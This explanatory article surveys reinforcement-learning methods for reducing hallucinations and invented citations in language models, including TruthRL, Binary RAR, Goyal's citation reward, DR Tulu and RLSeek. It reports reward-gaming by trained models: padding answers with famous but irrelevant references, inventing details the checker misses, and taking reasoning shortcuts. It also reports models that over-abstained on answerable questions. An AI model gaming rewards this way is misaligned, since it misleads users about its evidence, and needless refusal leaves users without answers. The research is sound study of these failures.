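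Under Meta's reward, adding a claim raises the expected score only if the claim is likely enough to be right, as in the tramway example. But the reward hardly ever favours declining to answer. A refusal, such as admitting to not knowing a stranger's birthday, has no supported claims, so it earns at most 0.1, and only if the judge prefers it. A single guess with probability p of being right earns p/2 on average from the first term.

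Wei and colleagues tested three of the thresholds in the table on CRAG, a set of factual questions with retrieved web pages. When they penalised abstention, the model abstained on 15.4 percent of the questions and got 26.9 percent wrong. With the neutral reward, it abstained on 24.0 percent and got 19.4 percent wrong. When they rewarded abstention, it abstained on 33.7 percent and got 15.8 percent wrong. The model's behaviour changed in the direction expected from the thresholds, although it was not given them.

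They consider the neutral reward best because it produced the highest score when they subtracted wrong answers from right ones. But that score values answers and abstentions exactly as the neutral reward does. If an abstention is worth half a point to the user, the model trained with a reward for abstaining scores 51.6 points per hundred questions, and the model trained with the neutral reward scores 49.2. The reward for abstaining should therefore differ between applications such as a hospital and a quiz app.

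GRPO applies the threshold by comparing each rollout's reward with the group's average. Suppose eight rollouts include two right answers, two abstentions and four wrong answers. The mean reward is −0.25, so the abstentions, at 0, have a positive advantage and become more likely. With four right answers and two wrong ones, the mean is 0.25 and abstentions become less likely. By Wei and colleagues' formula, a group discourages abstention only when right answers outnumber wrong ones, although they describe any group with a right answer as doing so.

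### What it costs in right answers

Across four sets of questions with retrieved pages, TruthRL cut an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's average rate of wrong answers from 54.1 to 18.8 percent and raised its rate of right answers from 37.7 to 44.4 percent. The researchers trained the model only on CRAG, so the improvement carried over to other kinds of questions. A version trained with a reward that scored answers only as right or wrong got 52.2 percent right and 47.7 percent wrong, and almost never abstained. Per hundred questions, TruthRL gave about eight fewer right answers than that version and about 29 fewer wrong ones.

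The training helped less when the model had no retrieved pages. Wrong answers fell from 53.1 to 20.5 percent, but right answers also fell slightly, from 32.1 to 31.0 percent. The training taught the model when to decline to answer but added no knowledge. By contrast, fine-tuning the same model on correct answers raised its errors to 75.2 percent and lowered its accuracy to 24.8 percent, much as Schulman had warned in 2023.

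The figures for Binary RAR look similar. The Washington team tested the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 on PopQA, a set of short questions about people, places and works. Out of 100 questions, it got about 20 right and 71 wrong before training, and abstained on 8. After training, it got 18 right and 27 wrong, and abstained on 55. When the team made it answer every question, its accuracy was the same as before training, so it hadn't lost any knowledge.

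The model was still wrong on about 60 percent of the PopQA questions it chose to answer. Under TruthRL's scoring, where a wrong answer cancels out a right one, it would have scored higher by answering none of them. Its training reward never favours guessing, so something else must have made it guess too often by that standard.

### What the KL penalty protects

The KL penalty and the decision to stop training early limited how far the model moved from the original. The full objective is the reward minus the penalty, which is β times the distance from the original model, so a larger β discourages change more strongly. In the version of their paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, Chen and colleagues say they have proved that Binary RAR makes answers with errors less likely while preserving the distribution of answers without errors.

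By a standard result, the ideal solution to this kind of objective multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(reward / β), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. All error-free answers earn the same reward, so they get the same multiplier and their probabilities stay in the same proportion to one another.

Suppose that when asked what year the tramway opened, a model gives the right answer, 1901, 20 percent of the time, says "I don't know" 10 percent of the time, and gives wrong years the rest of the time. If β is small, the ideal solution all but eliminates the wrong years, so the model says 1901 about two-thirds of the time and abstains about one-third of the time. The right answer is still twice as likely as the abstention, even though both earn a reward of 1.

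This holds for questions the model was trained on. On a new question, the model can't simply raise the probability of the right year, because it hasn't learned which year is right. Caution transfers to new questions more easily than knowledge does, which probably explains why abstentions rose so much on PopQA and right answers didn't.

The proof also does not rule out training making answers shorter. Suppose a model writes ten-claim answers 90 percent of the time and two-claim answers 10 percent of the time, and each claim has an independent 70 percent chance of being true. About 3 percent of the long answers are free of errors, compared with 49 percent of the short ones. If training keeps the error-free answers in their original proportions and discards the rest, short answers will make up 66 percent of the total.

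The Washington team saw this happen with β at 0.001, when the model wrote brief, uninformative answers and its AlpacaEval results fell. At 0.003, the answers stayed detailed. But the team also lists 0.001 for its successful 8-billion-parameter model, and 0.003 for the smaller one. The right setting seems to depend on the model, and a developer would have to find it by trial and error.

Wang and colleagues left out the KL penalty, and their models lost more true content. On LongFact, a set of questions that call for answers several paragraphs long, training raised the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3's share of correct claims from 90 to 97 percent, but the number of correct claims per answer fell from about 20 to 14. When the model answered from a supplied document, correct claims fell from about seven to four.

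They tried two other ways to keep answers informative. In the first, a judge rewarded answers that contained more information than the original model's, which had little effect on the number of claims. Rewarding the number of claims directly made the answers longer and gave the lowest accuracy of the methods they compared.

### How a faulty checker moves the threshold

All these thresholds assume that the checker is right. Take TruthRL's reward and a checker that wrongly rejects a share f of right answers and wrongly accepts a share m of wrong ones. Answering then pays only if the chance of being right exceeds

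(0.5 − m) / (1 − f − m).

With a 5 percent false-alarm rate and 80 percent recall, f is 0.05 and m is 0.2. The threshold drops from 50 to 40 percent because the checker accepts some wrong answers, which then earn a point. If the checker instead accepts no wrong answers but rejects half of the right ones, the threshold rises to 100 percent, and the model does best by not answering.

Wei and colleagues observed something like the second case when they replaced the language model that graded answers during training with a simple rule-based program. The trained model answered only 3.6 percent of the questions wrongly, which would look very good if hallucination rate were the only measure, but it also gave almost no right answers. A fixed rule presumably rejects correct answers in unexpected wording, so the model learned that it was better off not answering.

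False alarms also do more damage when one is enough to fail the whole answer. If a checker wrongly rejects 5 percent of true claims, and its mistakes are independent, an answer with five true claims passes 77 percent of the time and one with 20 passes only 36 percent. A reward that requires support for every claim, like Wang and colleagues', therefore pushes the model towards short answers even when all its claims are true.

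Binary RAR avoids much of this by penalising only contradictions. If the search returned irrelevant pages, every rollout in the group earns 1, so all the advantages are zero and the irrelevant pages do no harm. But the model can also invent details that the saved pages don't mention and still earn 1. This gap could be large, since most of the unsupported claims in Song and colleagues' sample were undecided rather than contradicted.

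The model seems not to have exploited the gap in the reward much. The Washington team's test of long answers was stricter than the reward, counting a claim as false unless evidence supported it, and the rate of false claims still fell by 24.4 points. Longer training might have produced a different result.

The choice of checker can also affect results in less predictable ways. Wang and colleagues used GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, as the checker and got worse results when they replaced it with Google's Gemini Flash. They think GPT-OSS worked better because it was stricter, although it also hallucinates.

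### Checking the reasoning as well

Li and Ng proposed reducing hallucinations in reasoning models by rewarding each step of the reasoning for being supported by evidence. Two of these studies tried rewarding reasoning and found little benefit.

Wang and colleagues had the checker verify every claim in the model's written reasoning. This took a lot of computation, and it improved results when the model worked from a supplied document but worsened them on LongFact. They suspect that the checker marked tentative ideas as false claims even when the model later rejected them. As a compromise, they had the model summarise its reasoning and the checker read only the summary.

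Wei and colleagues tried three ways of adding a score for reasoning quality. None improved on the plain three-valued reward, which had already improved the reasoning somewhat by itself. Neither result rules out Li and Ng's method, which differs from the methods tested, but scoring the final answer looks like the better place to start.

### The computing bill

Rewards have to be computed quickly, since training needs one for every rollout. The original VeriScore software took about two minutes per answer. With roughly 4,000 questions and four rollouts each, checking one answer at a time would have taken the Meta team about 22 days. The team rewrote the software to handle all of an answer's claims at once, which cut the time per answer to under five seconds.

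Checking still took up more than two-fifths of the hardware. The checker ran on 32 of Nvidia's H100 processors, while writing the rollouts and updating the model took another 40. The checker used a 70-billion-parameter model to train one with 8 billion.

Binary RAR takes less compute than VeriScore because its checker reads the whole answer once instead of extracting and testing each claim. The Washington team reports two to four times VeriScore's throughput, with the larger Qwen3 running on eight H100s. Saving the web pages in advance also avoids a new search for every rollout. Probe rewards like Goodfire's need no searches during training, but they require expensive labels first.

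### How far the results carry over

A model trained to admit when it doesn't know an answer may stop doing so when the prompt doesn't tell it to. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues included an instruction to say "I don't know" in half of their training prompts. When they left the instruction out of the test prompts, the model no longer recognised any unanswerable questions. They advise developers to keep such an instruction in the system prompt, the text that a chat service gives its model before the user's question.

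The share of biographies without an error rose from 5 to 44 percent for the Qwen3 model, but this counts refusals as free of errors. The trained model refused about 30 percent of the time, so it wrote an error-free biography for only about 14 percent of requests.

One attempt to repeat Binary RAR had mixed results. *Only Say What You Know* (May 2026) describes a competing method and, for comparison, retrains several models with both Chen teams' rewards. It measures the results with VeriScore's combined score, which reflects both how accurate an answer is and whether it says enough. Binary RAR raised this score from 61.5 to 68.1 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama, but only from 65.6 to 65.8 for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3. On biographies, Qwen3's score rose from 39.9 to 40.1.

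The combined score isn't a hallucination rate, so these numbers aren't directly comparable with the Washington team's. But if a model keeps its correct claims and drops most of its false ones, its combined score should rise clearly, and Qwen3's didn't. The retraining may have used different questions or a less suitable β, and researchers have little reason to tune a rival's method carefully. Still, the result is a reason to wait for a neutral replication before relying on the biography figures.

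The competing method, calibration-aware generation, uses no reinforcement learning. VeriScore checks each step of a model's reasoning, and the researchers label the step reliable or unreliable. GPT-5 then rewrites the final answer so that it relies only on the reliable steps. The model learns by imitation to write both the labels and the more cautious answer, so it later labels its own reasoning without a checker. This raised the combined score to 71.8 for Llama and 69.1 for Qwen3. Because the rewriting only removes or softens what the model already wrote, it largely avoids teaching the model to state facts it doesn't know.

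Nearly all of these experiments used models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, far smaller than the ones behind commercial chatbots. Wei and colleagues tested the largest model, a Llama with 70 billion parameters. On CRAG, TruthRL cut wrong answers from 45.1 to 21.5 percent for a 3-billion-parameter Llama, and from 26.4 to 17.3 percent for the 70-billion-parameter one. Training removed a smaller share of the larger model's errors.

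Across all four question sets, the trained 70-billion-parameter model gave fewer wrong answers than GPT-5 (21.0 percent versus 28.3 percent), but also fewer right ones (51 percent versus 65 percent).

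## Training a model to cite sources that exist and support it

The rewards described so far score claims, so a model can earn them while citing papers that don't exist. A reward can score the references instead. What the model learns then depends on where its references come from. A model that works from memory can at best learn to recall publications from its pretraining data. If it is given a set of documents, every source exists, and it has to learn to match each sentence to a document that supports it. A model with a search engine also has to find the documents and open them before citing them. Developers can also train the checker to get better at comparing a text with its source.

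### Recalling references from memory

*Reducing Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Goyal's Stanford course project from June 2026, tests whether reinforcement learning can improve a model's recall of real references. It has not been peer reviewed. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered medical questions without a search engine, and a checking program rejected 85.5 percent of its references as invented. Goyal suspected that the model had learned many real references in pretraining but had never been rewarded for reproducing them accurately.

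He trained it with GRPO on 1,479 questions about COVID-19, with four rollouts per question, and tested it on 40 other medical questions, again with four answers to each. For an answer with N references, the reward is

R = (valid − 2 × invalid) / N − 0.1 × (sentences without a reference / all sentences).

An answer with no references gets −1.

The checking program is a modified version of CheckIfExist, one of the tools that Badalova and Mayr tested. If a reference includes a DOI, the program looks it up in CrossRef, a registry of scholarly publications, and compares the titles. If there is no DOI, or the lookup fails, it searches CrossRef and OpenAlex, an open index of research, by title and author. It then scores each record it finds. Title similarity counts for two-thirds of the basic score and author similarity for one-third, with bonus points for a matching year and journal. The program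 counts a reference as valid if the best record scores at least 70 and its title is similar enough to the cited one.

This test is lenient. A reference with a perfect title but completely wrong authors gets about 67 points, and the correct year adds 40, so it passes. Under *CiteAudit*'s definition, it would count as hallucinated.

On 47 references whose status was already known, the program accepted no false ones and rejected about 7.7 percent of the real ones. Goyal's counts imply that only about nine of the 47 were false. A program that wrongly accepted a quarter of false references would still have about a one-in-13 chance of catching all nine, so the perfect result isn't strong evidence. The true rejection rate for real references may also be higher than 7.7 percent, since the original CheckIfExist did far worse on sound references in Badalova and Mayr's test, although many of those references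 came from PDF files.

After 750 training steps, the share of invented references had fallen from 85.5 to 76.7 percent. Most of this drop happened because real references rose from about 1.0 to 1.8 per answer on average. Invented references fell only from 6.2 to 5.9 per answer.

The reward improved on 30 of the 40 questions, which would rarely happen by chance. But Goyal ran each training setup with only one random seed and picked the best stopping point using the same 40 questions he reports results on, so the 8.8-point drop is less certain than his statistics suggest. A 3-billion-parameter Llama also did best at step 750, which is some evidence that the peak isn't an accident.

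Further training didn't help. By the end, the model invented 79.7 percent of its references, a rise small enough to be chance. Goyal tested and rejected two explanations, that the model had become less cautious in its wording and that the rewards within each group varied too little to learn from. He thinks the model had most likely drifted too far from its original state and begun to lose the memorized information it relied on. Size mattered more than this training, since a Llama model with 70 billion parameters that hadn't received it invented 68.5 percent of its references.

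Training also reduced the share of references with a DOI from 54 to 14 percent. Goyal takes this as a sign that the model had learned to cite more carefully, but the way the references are checked could also explain it. When a DOI leads to the wrong paper, the checking program gives the reference a failing score, apparently without searching for its title. If the same reference has no DOI, the program goes straight to the title search, and the reference may pass. Part of the improvement could therefore come from leaving out DOIs that the model used to get wrong. Removing the DOIs from the untrained model's references and checking them again would show how large that part is.

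### What a reward for existence encourages

The constructed tramway answer has five real references, three invented ones, and two unreferenced sentences out of ten, so under this formula it scores (5 − 6)/8 − 0.1 × 2/10, or −0.145. The model could change that score in several ways without changing any of the answer's claims.

| Change to the references | Score |
|---|---|
| None | −0.145 |
| Delete all eight | −1 |
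| Delete the three invented ones | 0.95 |
| Delete those three and the two real ones that don't support their sentences | 0.93 |
| Replace the three invented ones with real papers on other subjects | 0.98 |

Deleting the invented references brings the score close to the maximum of 1, though two of the remaining five still don't support their sentences. Removing those two would also make the answer more honest, but it would lower the score because two more sentences would lack a reference. The version padded with irrelevant papers scores highest.

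The trained model seems to have moved in that direction. Across the 160 test answers, mentions of the New England Journal of Medicine rose from 68 to 89. This improved some answers, such as one about irritable bowel syndrome that began to cite a real review from that journal. But on a question about how cannabidiol, a compound from cannabis, affects liver enzymes, the model replaced a reference on exactly that subject with better-known papers on anxiety, epilepsy and schizophrenia. A famous paper is easier to recall correctly, and the reward doesn't depend on whether the paper is relevant.

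The formula also gave the model an incentive to cite nothing, which the model didn't exploit. Its average reward after training was −1.31, lower than the fixed −1 for an answer with no references. Goyal set that penalty to stop the model from avoiding bad references by giving none. Ignoring the small deduction for sentences without references, an answer scores 3v − 2, where v is the share of its references that are real. This beats −1 only if more than a third of them are real, and the trained model reached 23 percent.

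GRPO can only reinforce behaviour that appears in the rollouts. The model gave seven or eight references per answer throughout, so it probably almost never produced an answer without any. A different starting model might have found the shortcut of citing nothing. Readers might have preferred that, since an answer with no references misleads them less than one with six false ones.

Goyal ran six tests for reward hacking and concluded that the gain was genuine. The model didn't reuse the same references across questions or crowd several into one sentence. He emphasized the answers with a positive reward, which contained 2.5 references on average before training and 7.5 after. But only about 2 percent of the 160 answers had a positive reward, so those averages come from three and four answers. The share of answers whose references were all invented fell from 39 to 28 percent, which is better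 evidence. None of the six tests measured whether the references supported the answer.

### Citing supplied documents

Developers were training models to cite documents before ChatGPT existed. OpenAI's WebGPT (2021) collected quotations with a text-only web browser, then wrote an answer that cited them. DeepMind's GopherCite (2022) supported each answer with a word-for-word quotation from a web page. Both learned from the preferences of human raters, who saw the evidence next to each answer. This partly fixes the problem of raters not looking up sources, because they can compare a sentence with its quotation in seconds.

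DeepMind reported that people found GopherCite's answers plausible and supported 80 percent of the time on a set of real search questions. The figure rose to 90 percent when the model did not answer the third of the questions where its confidence was lowest. DeepMind also warned that a claim can be supported and still be false.

*Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards* (Sim, Pala and colleagues, 2025) replaced the raters with automatic checks. Its method, Ground-GRPO, gives the model a question and several documents. The model has to answer with numbered citations, or refuse if the documents don't contain the answer.

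A statement that contains a correct answer earns 0.5. It earns another 0.5 if its citation supports it and loses 0.5 if not. A small language model decides whether the cited document implies the statement. A correct statement with a bad citation therefore earns 0, the same as a wrong statement. The citation score applies only to correct statements, so a misleading citation doesn't lower the score of a wrong one.

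Training has two stages. The first uses 300 questions that the documents answer. The second uses 3,000 questions, half of which the documents don't answer, and adds a reward for refusing those and answering the others. Sim and colleagues separated the stages because learning to answer, cite and refuse all at once gave too noisy a signal. Training in both stages led to scores 6.8 percent higher on average than training in the second alone.

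The score used to evaluate Ground-GRPO averages three measures: whether the answers are correct, whether the model refuses the right questions, and whether its citations are sufficient and not redundant. Training with Ground-GRPO raised this score by an average of 11.5 points for models that reason before answering and 7.0 points for models that don't. In the models that don't, citation quality improved the most, by 16.4 percent. Without reasoning, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 raised its citation score on the ASQA question set from 74.7 to 88.0.

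These averages don't show some failures. Before training, the version of Llama without reasoning refused nearly every question. After training, it answered all of them, including the 793 out of 1,000 in one test that couldn't be answered from the documents. The first stage of training may have caused this. It contains no questions that the model should refuse, so it discourages refusals, and once the model stops refusing, the second stage has no refusals to reinforce.

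Qwen3 did the opposite on specialist questions unlike those in its training. Its citation score rose from 54.2 to 82.5, but it answered only 29 percent of the questions, down from 99 percent, and its score for correct answers fell from 37.0 to 29.6. The citation score probably rose partly because the model skipped questions for which good citations were hard to find. Refusing is right when the documents are inadequate, so the lower answer rate isn't a fault in itself, but the citation score alone would overstate the improvement.

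Imitation also worked well, as it had on InstructGPT's summarising tasks, where the facts were also supplied. Among models without reasoning, those that learned from examples written largely by GPT-4 did better overall than those trained with Ground-GRPO alone, though the imitation models had about 27,000 examples and the others roughly 3,000. When Sim and colleagues applied Ground-GRPO after imitation, citations improved by 2.4 percent on average. The overall score rose on questions that need an explanation but fell by 7 to 10 percent on questions that need a list. The trained models had become cautious and often listed only one or two items when the documents contained more. The scoring may also explain part of the fall, because it requires an exact match and so penalises small differences in wording.

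### Searching before citing

*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai et al., 2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 to write research reports from documents it chooses itself. The model can search the web, open web pages and search scientific papers. It was first trained to imitate about 16,000 examples, written mostly by GPT-5, and then trained with RL. It attaches each citation to a particular passage that a tool returned, rather than to a whole page.

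Part of the reward scores citations. A language model splits the report into claims and judges each one in two ways. It rates the cited passages' support for the claim as full (1), partial (0.5) or none (0), and it decides whether they are relevant (1) or not (0). The claim's score f combines support r and relevance p as

f = 2rp / (r + p),

and is 0 if both are 0. A claim without a citation scores 1 if it doesn't need one and 0 if it does. The citation reward is then

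0.6 × (average f) + 0.4 × (share of citations that point to a passage the model retrieved).

In the tramway answer, three of the ten claims have a supporting source. If all ten need a citation, the average f is 0.3. If the five real references count as retrieved passages, the reward is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 5/8, or 0.43. Deleting the invented references or replacing them with real but irrelevant sources raises the reward to 0.58, so padding has no advantage over deletion, although it did under Goyal's formula. To score much higher, the model has to find support for more of its claims or drop the claims that have none.

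On its own, this reward would favour a report containing only the three supported sentences, which would score 1. The main reward therefore comes from a list of criteria for each question. GPT-4.1 writes the first criteria after reading search results. During training, it compares several of the model's reports and adds criteria that separate the better from the worse. It can also add negative criteria when it detects a trick, such as copying retrieved text word for word, which makes the citations look very accurate.

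The model's average score on four tests of long research answers rose from 53.9 after imitation training to 65.6 after RL, about level with OpenAI Deep Research at 64.9. On the test of scientific literature, which also scores citations, it rose from 72.3 to 88.3. The citation reward does not seem to explain this second gain. Shao and colleagues used it only for the first 650 steps of the main run, and when they split one run into versions with and without it, the two performed about equally well. They attribute the improvement to the criteria.

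So the citation reward may add little once a model has learned from well-cited examples and receives useful criteria. The result doesn't show whether the reward would help a model that had neither. The language model that scores the reports also didn't have to be strong. When the original Qwen3 wrote and applied the criteria, the average after 1,000 steps was 58.3, compared with 59.6 using the GPT models.

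Systems with good citations didn't always reach correct conclusions. On 47 questions about disease-causing gene variants, written with medical experts, systems based on GPT-5 and Gemini found more of the facts the experts wanted than DR Tulu did, but DR Tulu was competitive on the share of cited claims that the source fully supported.

### Rewarding a chain of evidence

In *Chaining the Evidence*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) found clearer signs that a citation reward helps. They trained models on questions whose short answers take several steps to find. An invented example is "What is the birthplace of the engineer who designed the main tram depot in the city that hosted a certain world's fair?" The model has to identify the city, then the engineer, then the birthplace. A reward based only on the right birthplace would also go to a model that guessed the engineer and never checked the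 city.

Before training, a language model breaks each question into statements with blanks, such as "[engineer] designed the main tram depot in [city]". A statement counts towards the reward if the final answer from the model being trained fills in every blank, the pages it cites support the completed statement, and other supported statements connect that statement to the final answer. The last condition prevents the model from earning credit for naming a city and an engineer unrelated to the birthplace it gives as its answer.

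The full reward for a correct answer is

0.7 + 0.3 × (share of statements that count / highest share in the group).

A rollout with a wrong answer gets 0. If two rollouts have the right answer, and the best in the group satisfies eight of ten statements while the other satisfies four, the best gets 1.0 and the other gets 0.85.

Zhang and colleagues compared this with a reward for correct answers only, using a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model already trained on examples. The table covers difficult search questions that all three versions solved. The questions break down into an average of about ten statements each.

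| Training | Pages cited | Statements supported by those pages | Supported and connected to the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 3.8 | 6.2 | 4.5 |
| RL for the right answer | 3.5 | 5.3 | 4.0 |
| RL for the right answer and citations | 4.3 | 6.6 | 5.2 |

Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers made the model cite fewer pages and support less of its answer than before. This is more direct evidence for Li and Ng's concern than their own comparison of reasoning models, because the starting model and questions were the same and only the reward differed. Rewarding citations more than reversed the loss, but it raised the share of supported statements by less than ten percentage points over the model trained only on examples. About a third of the statements still lacked support in the cited pages.

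The citation reward also improved accuracy. On the full test, with room for long searches, the model trained on examples answered 20.5 percent of the questions correctly. RL that rewarded only right answers lowered that to 18.9 percent, and RL with the citation reward raised it to 24.8 percent. Zhang and colleagues report that the model rewarded only for right answers took shortcuts, such as settling on an answer after following only the last few steps of a question.

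They also tried giving credit for citations even when the final answer was wrong. A smaller model trained this way got 13.3 percent right, compared with 14.1 percent before RL and 17.5 percent under the normal rule, which gives credit for citations only when the answer is right. In a group with few correct answers, a well-cited wrong answer could score above average, so training reinforced it. The normal rule avoids this but never rewards a model for reporting that it searched carefully and couldn't find the answer.

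The method is limited as a way to teach citation because it needs questions that break down into known steps, and requests for open-ended reports usually don't. It also compares each statement with all the cited pages together, so a model could attach the wrong page to a sentence and still earn full credit if it cited the right page elsewhere. The language model doing the comparison seems fairly reliable, since people who reviewed 164 of its verdicts on statements agreed with 95.1 percent of them.

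### Training the checker

All these rewards depend on a model that can tell whether a source supports a sentence. Huang, Wen and colleagues used RL to train such a model in *RLSeek* (ACL 2026). Their detector reads a source and a text based on it, reasons step by step, and marks the exact words that the source contradicts or doesn't support. The main reward measures how well these markings overlap with the ones people made in the training texts.

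They began by studying the mistakes of a detector trained with that reward alone, comparing cases where its markings had no overlap with the correct ones to cases where they had some. When there was no overlap, the detector's reasoning was about 20 percentage points more likely to contain no quotation from the source. In one example, a listing says that a restaurant offers takeaway food, and an article based on it adds that the restaurant does catering. A detector can wrongly claim that the listing mentions catering, but this is harder if it has to quote the relevant part, because the listing contains no such passage.

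This was only a correlation, since difficult texts might cause both the missing quotations and the errors. Huang and colleagues then tested the idea by telling the detector to quote the source at every step of its checking and subtracting a penalty from its reward for missing or inexact quotations. If a step has no quotation, the penalty is 0.5. Otherwise, a program finds the longest stretch of each quotation that appears word for word in the source, and the penalty is the average share of a quotation outside that stretch. If 30 characters of a 40-character quotation match, that quotation's share is 0.25.

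Without the penalty, the detector paraphrased or added words even when told to quote, so its quotations matched the source for only about 55 percent of their length. With the penalty, the match was close to 100 percent. The 7-billion-parameter detector's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 54.9 to 57.5. This modest gain supports the view that quoting helps the detector reach the right verdict.

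The table gives averages over summaries, answers to questions, and articles written from structured data. Precision here is the share of the text marked by the detector that people had also marked, and recall is the share of people's markings that the detector found.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, told to quote | 30.5% | 74.4% | 43.2 |
| o3, told to quote | 44.1% | 64.0% | 52.1 |
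| 7 billion parameters, RL on overlap alone | 64.9% | 47.3% | 54.4 |
| 7 billion parameters, RL with quotation penalty | 65.0% | 52.1% | 57.5 |
| 14 billion parameters, RL with quotation penalty | 64.5% | 56.5% | 60.1 |

The small trained detectors have better overall scores than GPT-5 and o3, but they had the advantage of training on texts marked by the same kind of annotators as the test texts. This taught them the annotators' conventions, such as how many words to mark around an error. GPT-5 wrongly marked far more text but found more of the errors, so it might suit a reviewer who would rather read extra flags than miss a mistake. In judging only whether a text contained any unsupported words, the 14-billion-parameter detector reached 84.8 percent precision and 85.4 percent recall.

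Because the quotation penalty needs no second AI, applying the same test to the model that writes the answers would take little computation. A developer could require that model to include a quotation with every citation, but the test wouldn't show whether the quoted words were the relevant ones.

### What these rewards seldom test

Suppose the tramway answer wrongly dates the opening to 1903 and cites the guidebook that gives that year. If the scholarly indexes list the guidebook, Goyal's program accepts the reference. The judge in DR Tulu would find the sentence fully supported and give it the highest score. Huang and colleagues' detector would mark nothing because it assumes the source is correct. They say the quality of retrieved documents is outside the scope of their work.

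Rewarding support could push a model towards worse sources. For example, a historian might write that the line "probably" opened in 1901, while the guidebook says it opened in 1903. A sentence giving the guidebook's date would be fully supported. The historian only partially supports a sentence saying that the line opened in 1901, so it would score 0.67 instead of 1 under DR Tulu's formula. The model could score 1 either by adding the historian's "probably" or by choosing the guidebook. None of these experiments measured which happens more often.

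A source can also be out of date. A 2019 web page may support a sentence about who runs the trams "today", even though another company has since taken over. A retracted study normally keeps its DOI and index records, so it passes an existence check. These problems are easier to fix than that of an unreliable guidebook, because a program can compare publication dates and look for retraction notices. Goyal's formula does neither, and a model that tends to cite famous papers may well tend to cite old ones too.

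Whether an answer represents its sources fairly is harder to score one sentence at a time. If four studies find that a drug doesn't work and one finds that it does, a report can cite only the favourable study and support every sentence. Shao and colleagues list selective citation among the harms that systems like theirs could make worse. Their citation judge checks only the passages the report cites, so it would miss the four studies that the model retrieved but left out.

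Training could catch this omission, because the system records everything the model retrieved. GPT-4.1 reads those records when it writes new criteria for DR Tulu, so it could add one that requires the report to mention the contrary studies. The test on gene variants comes closest to measuring whether a report does so, since it scores whether the report explains how its sources relate to one another. That score was used in the evaluation but not in the reward.
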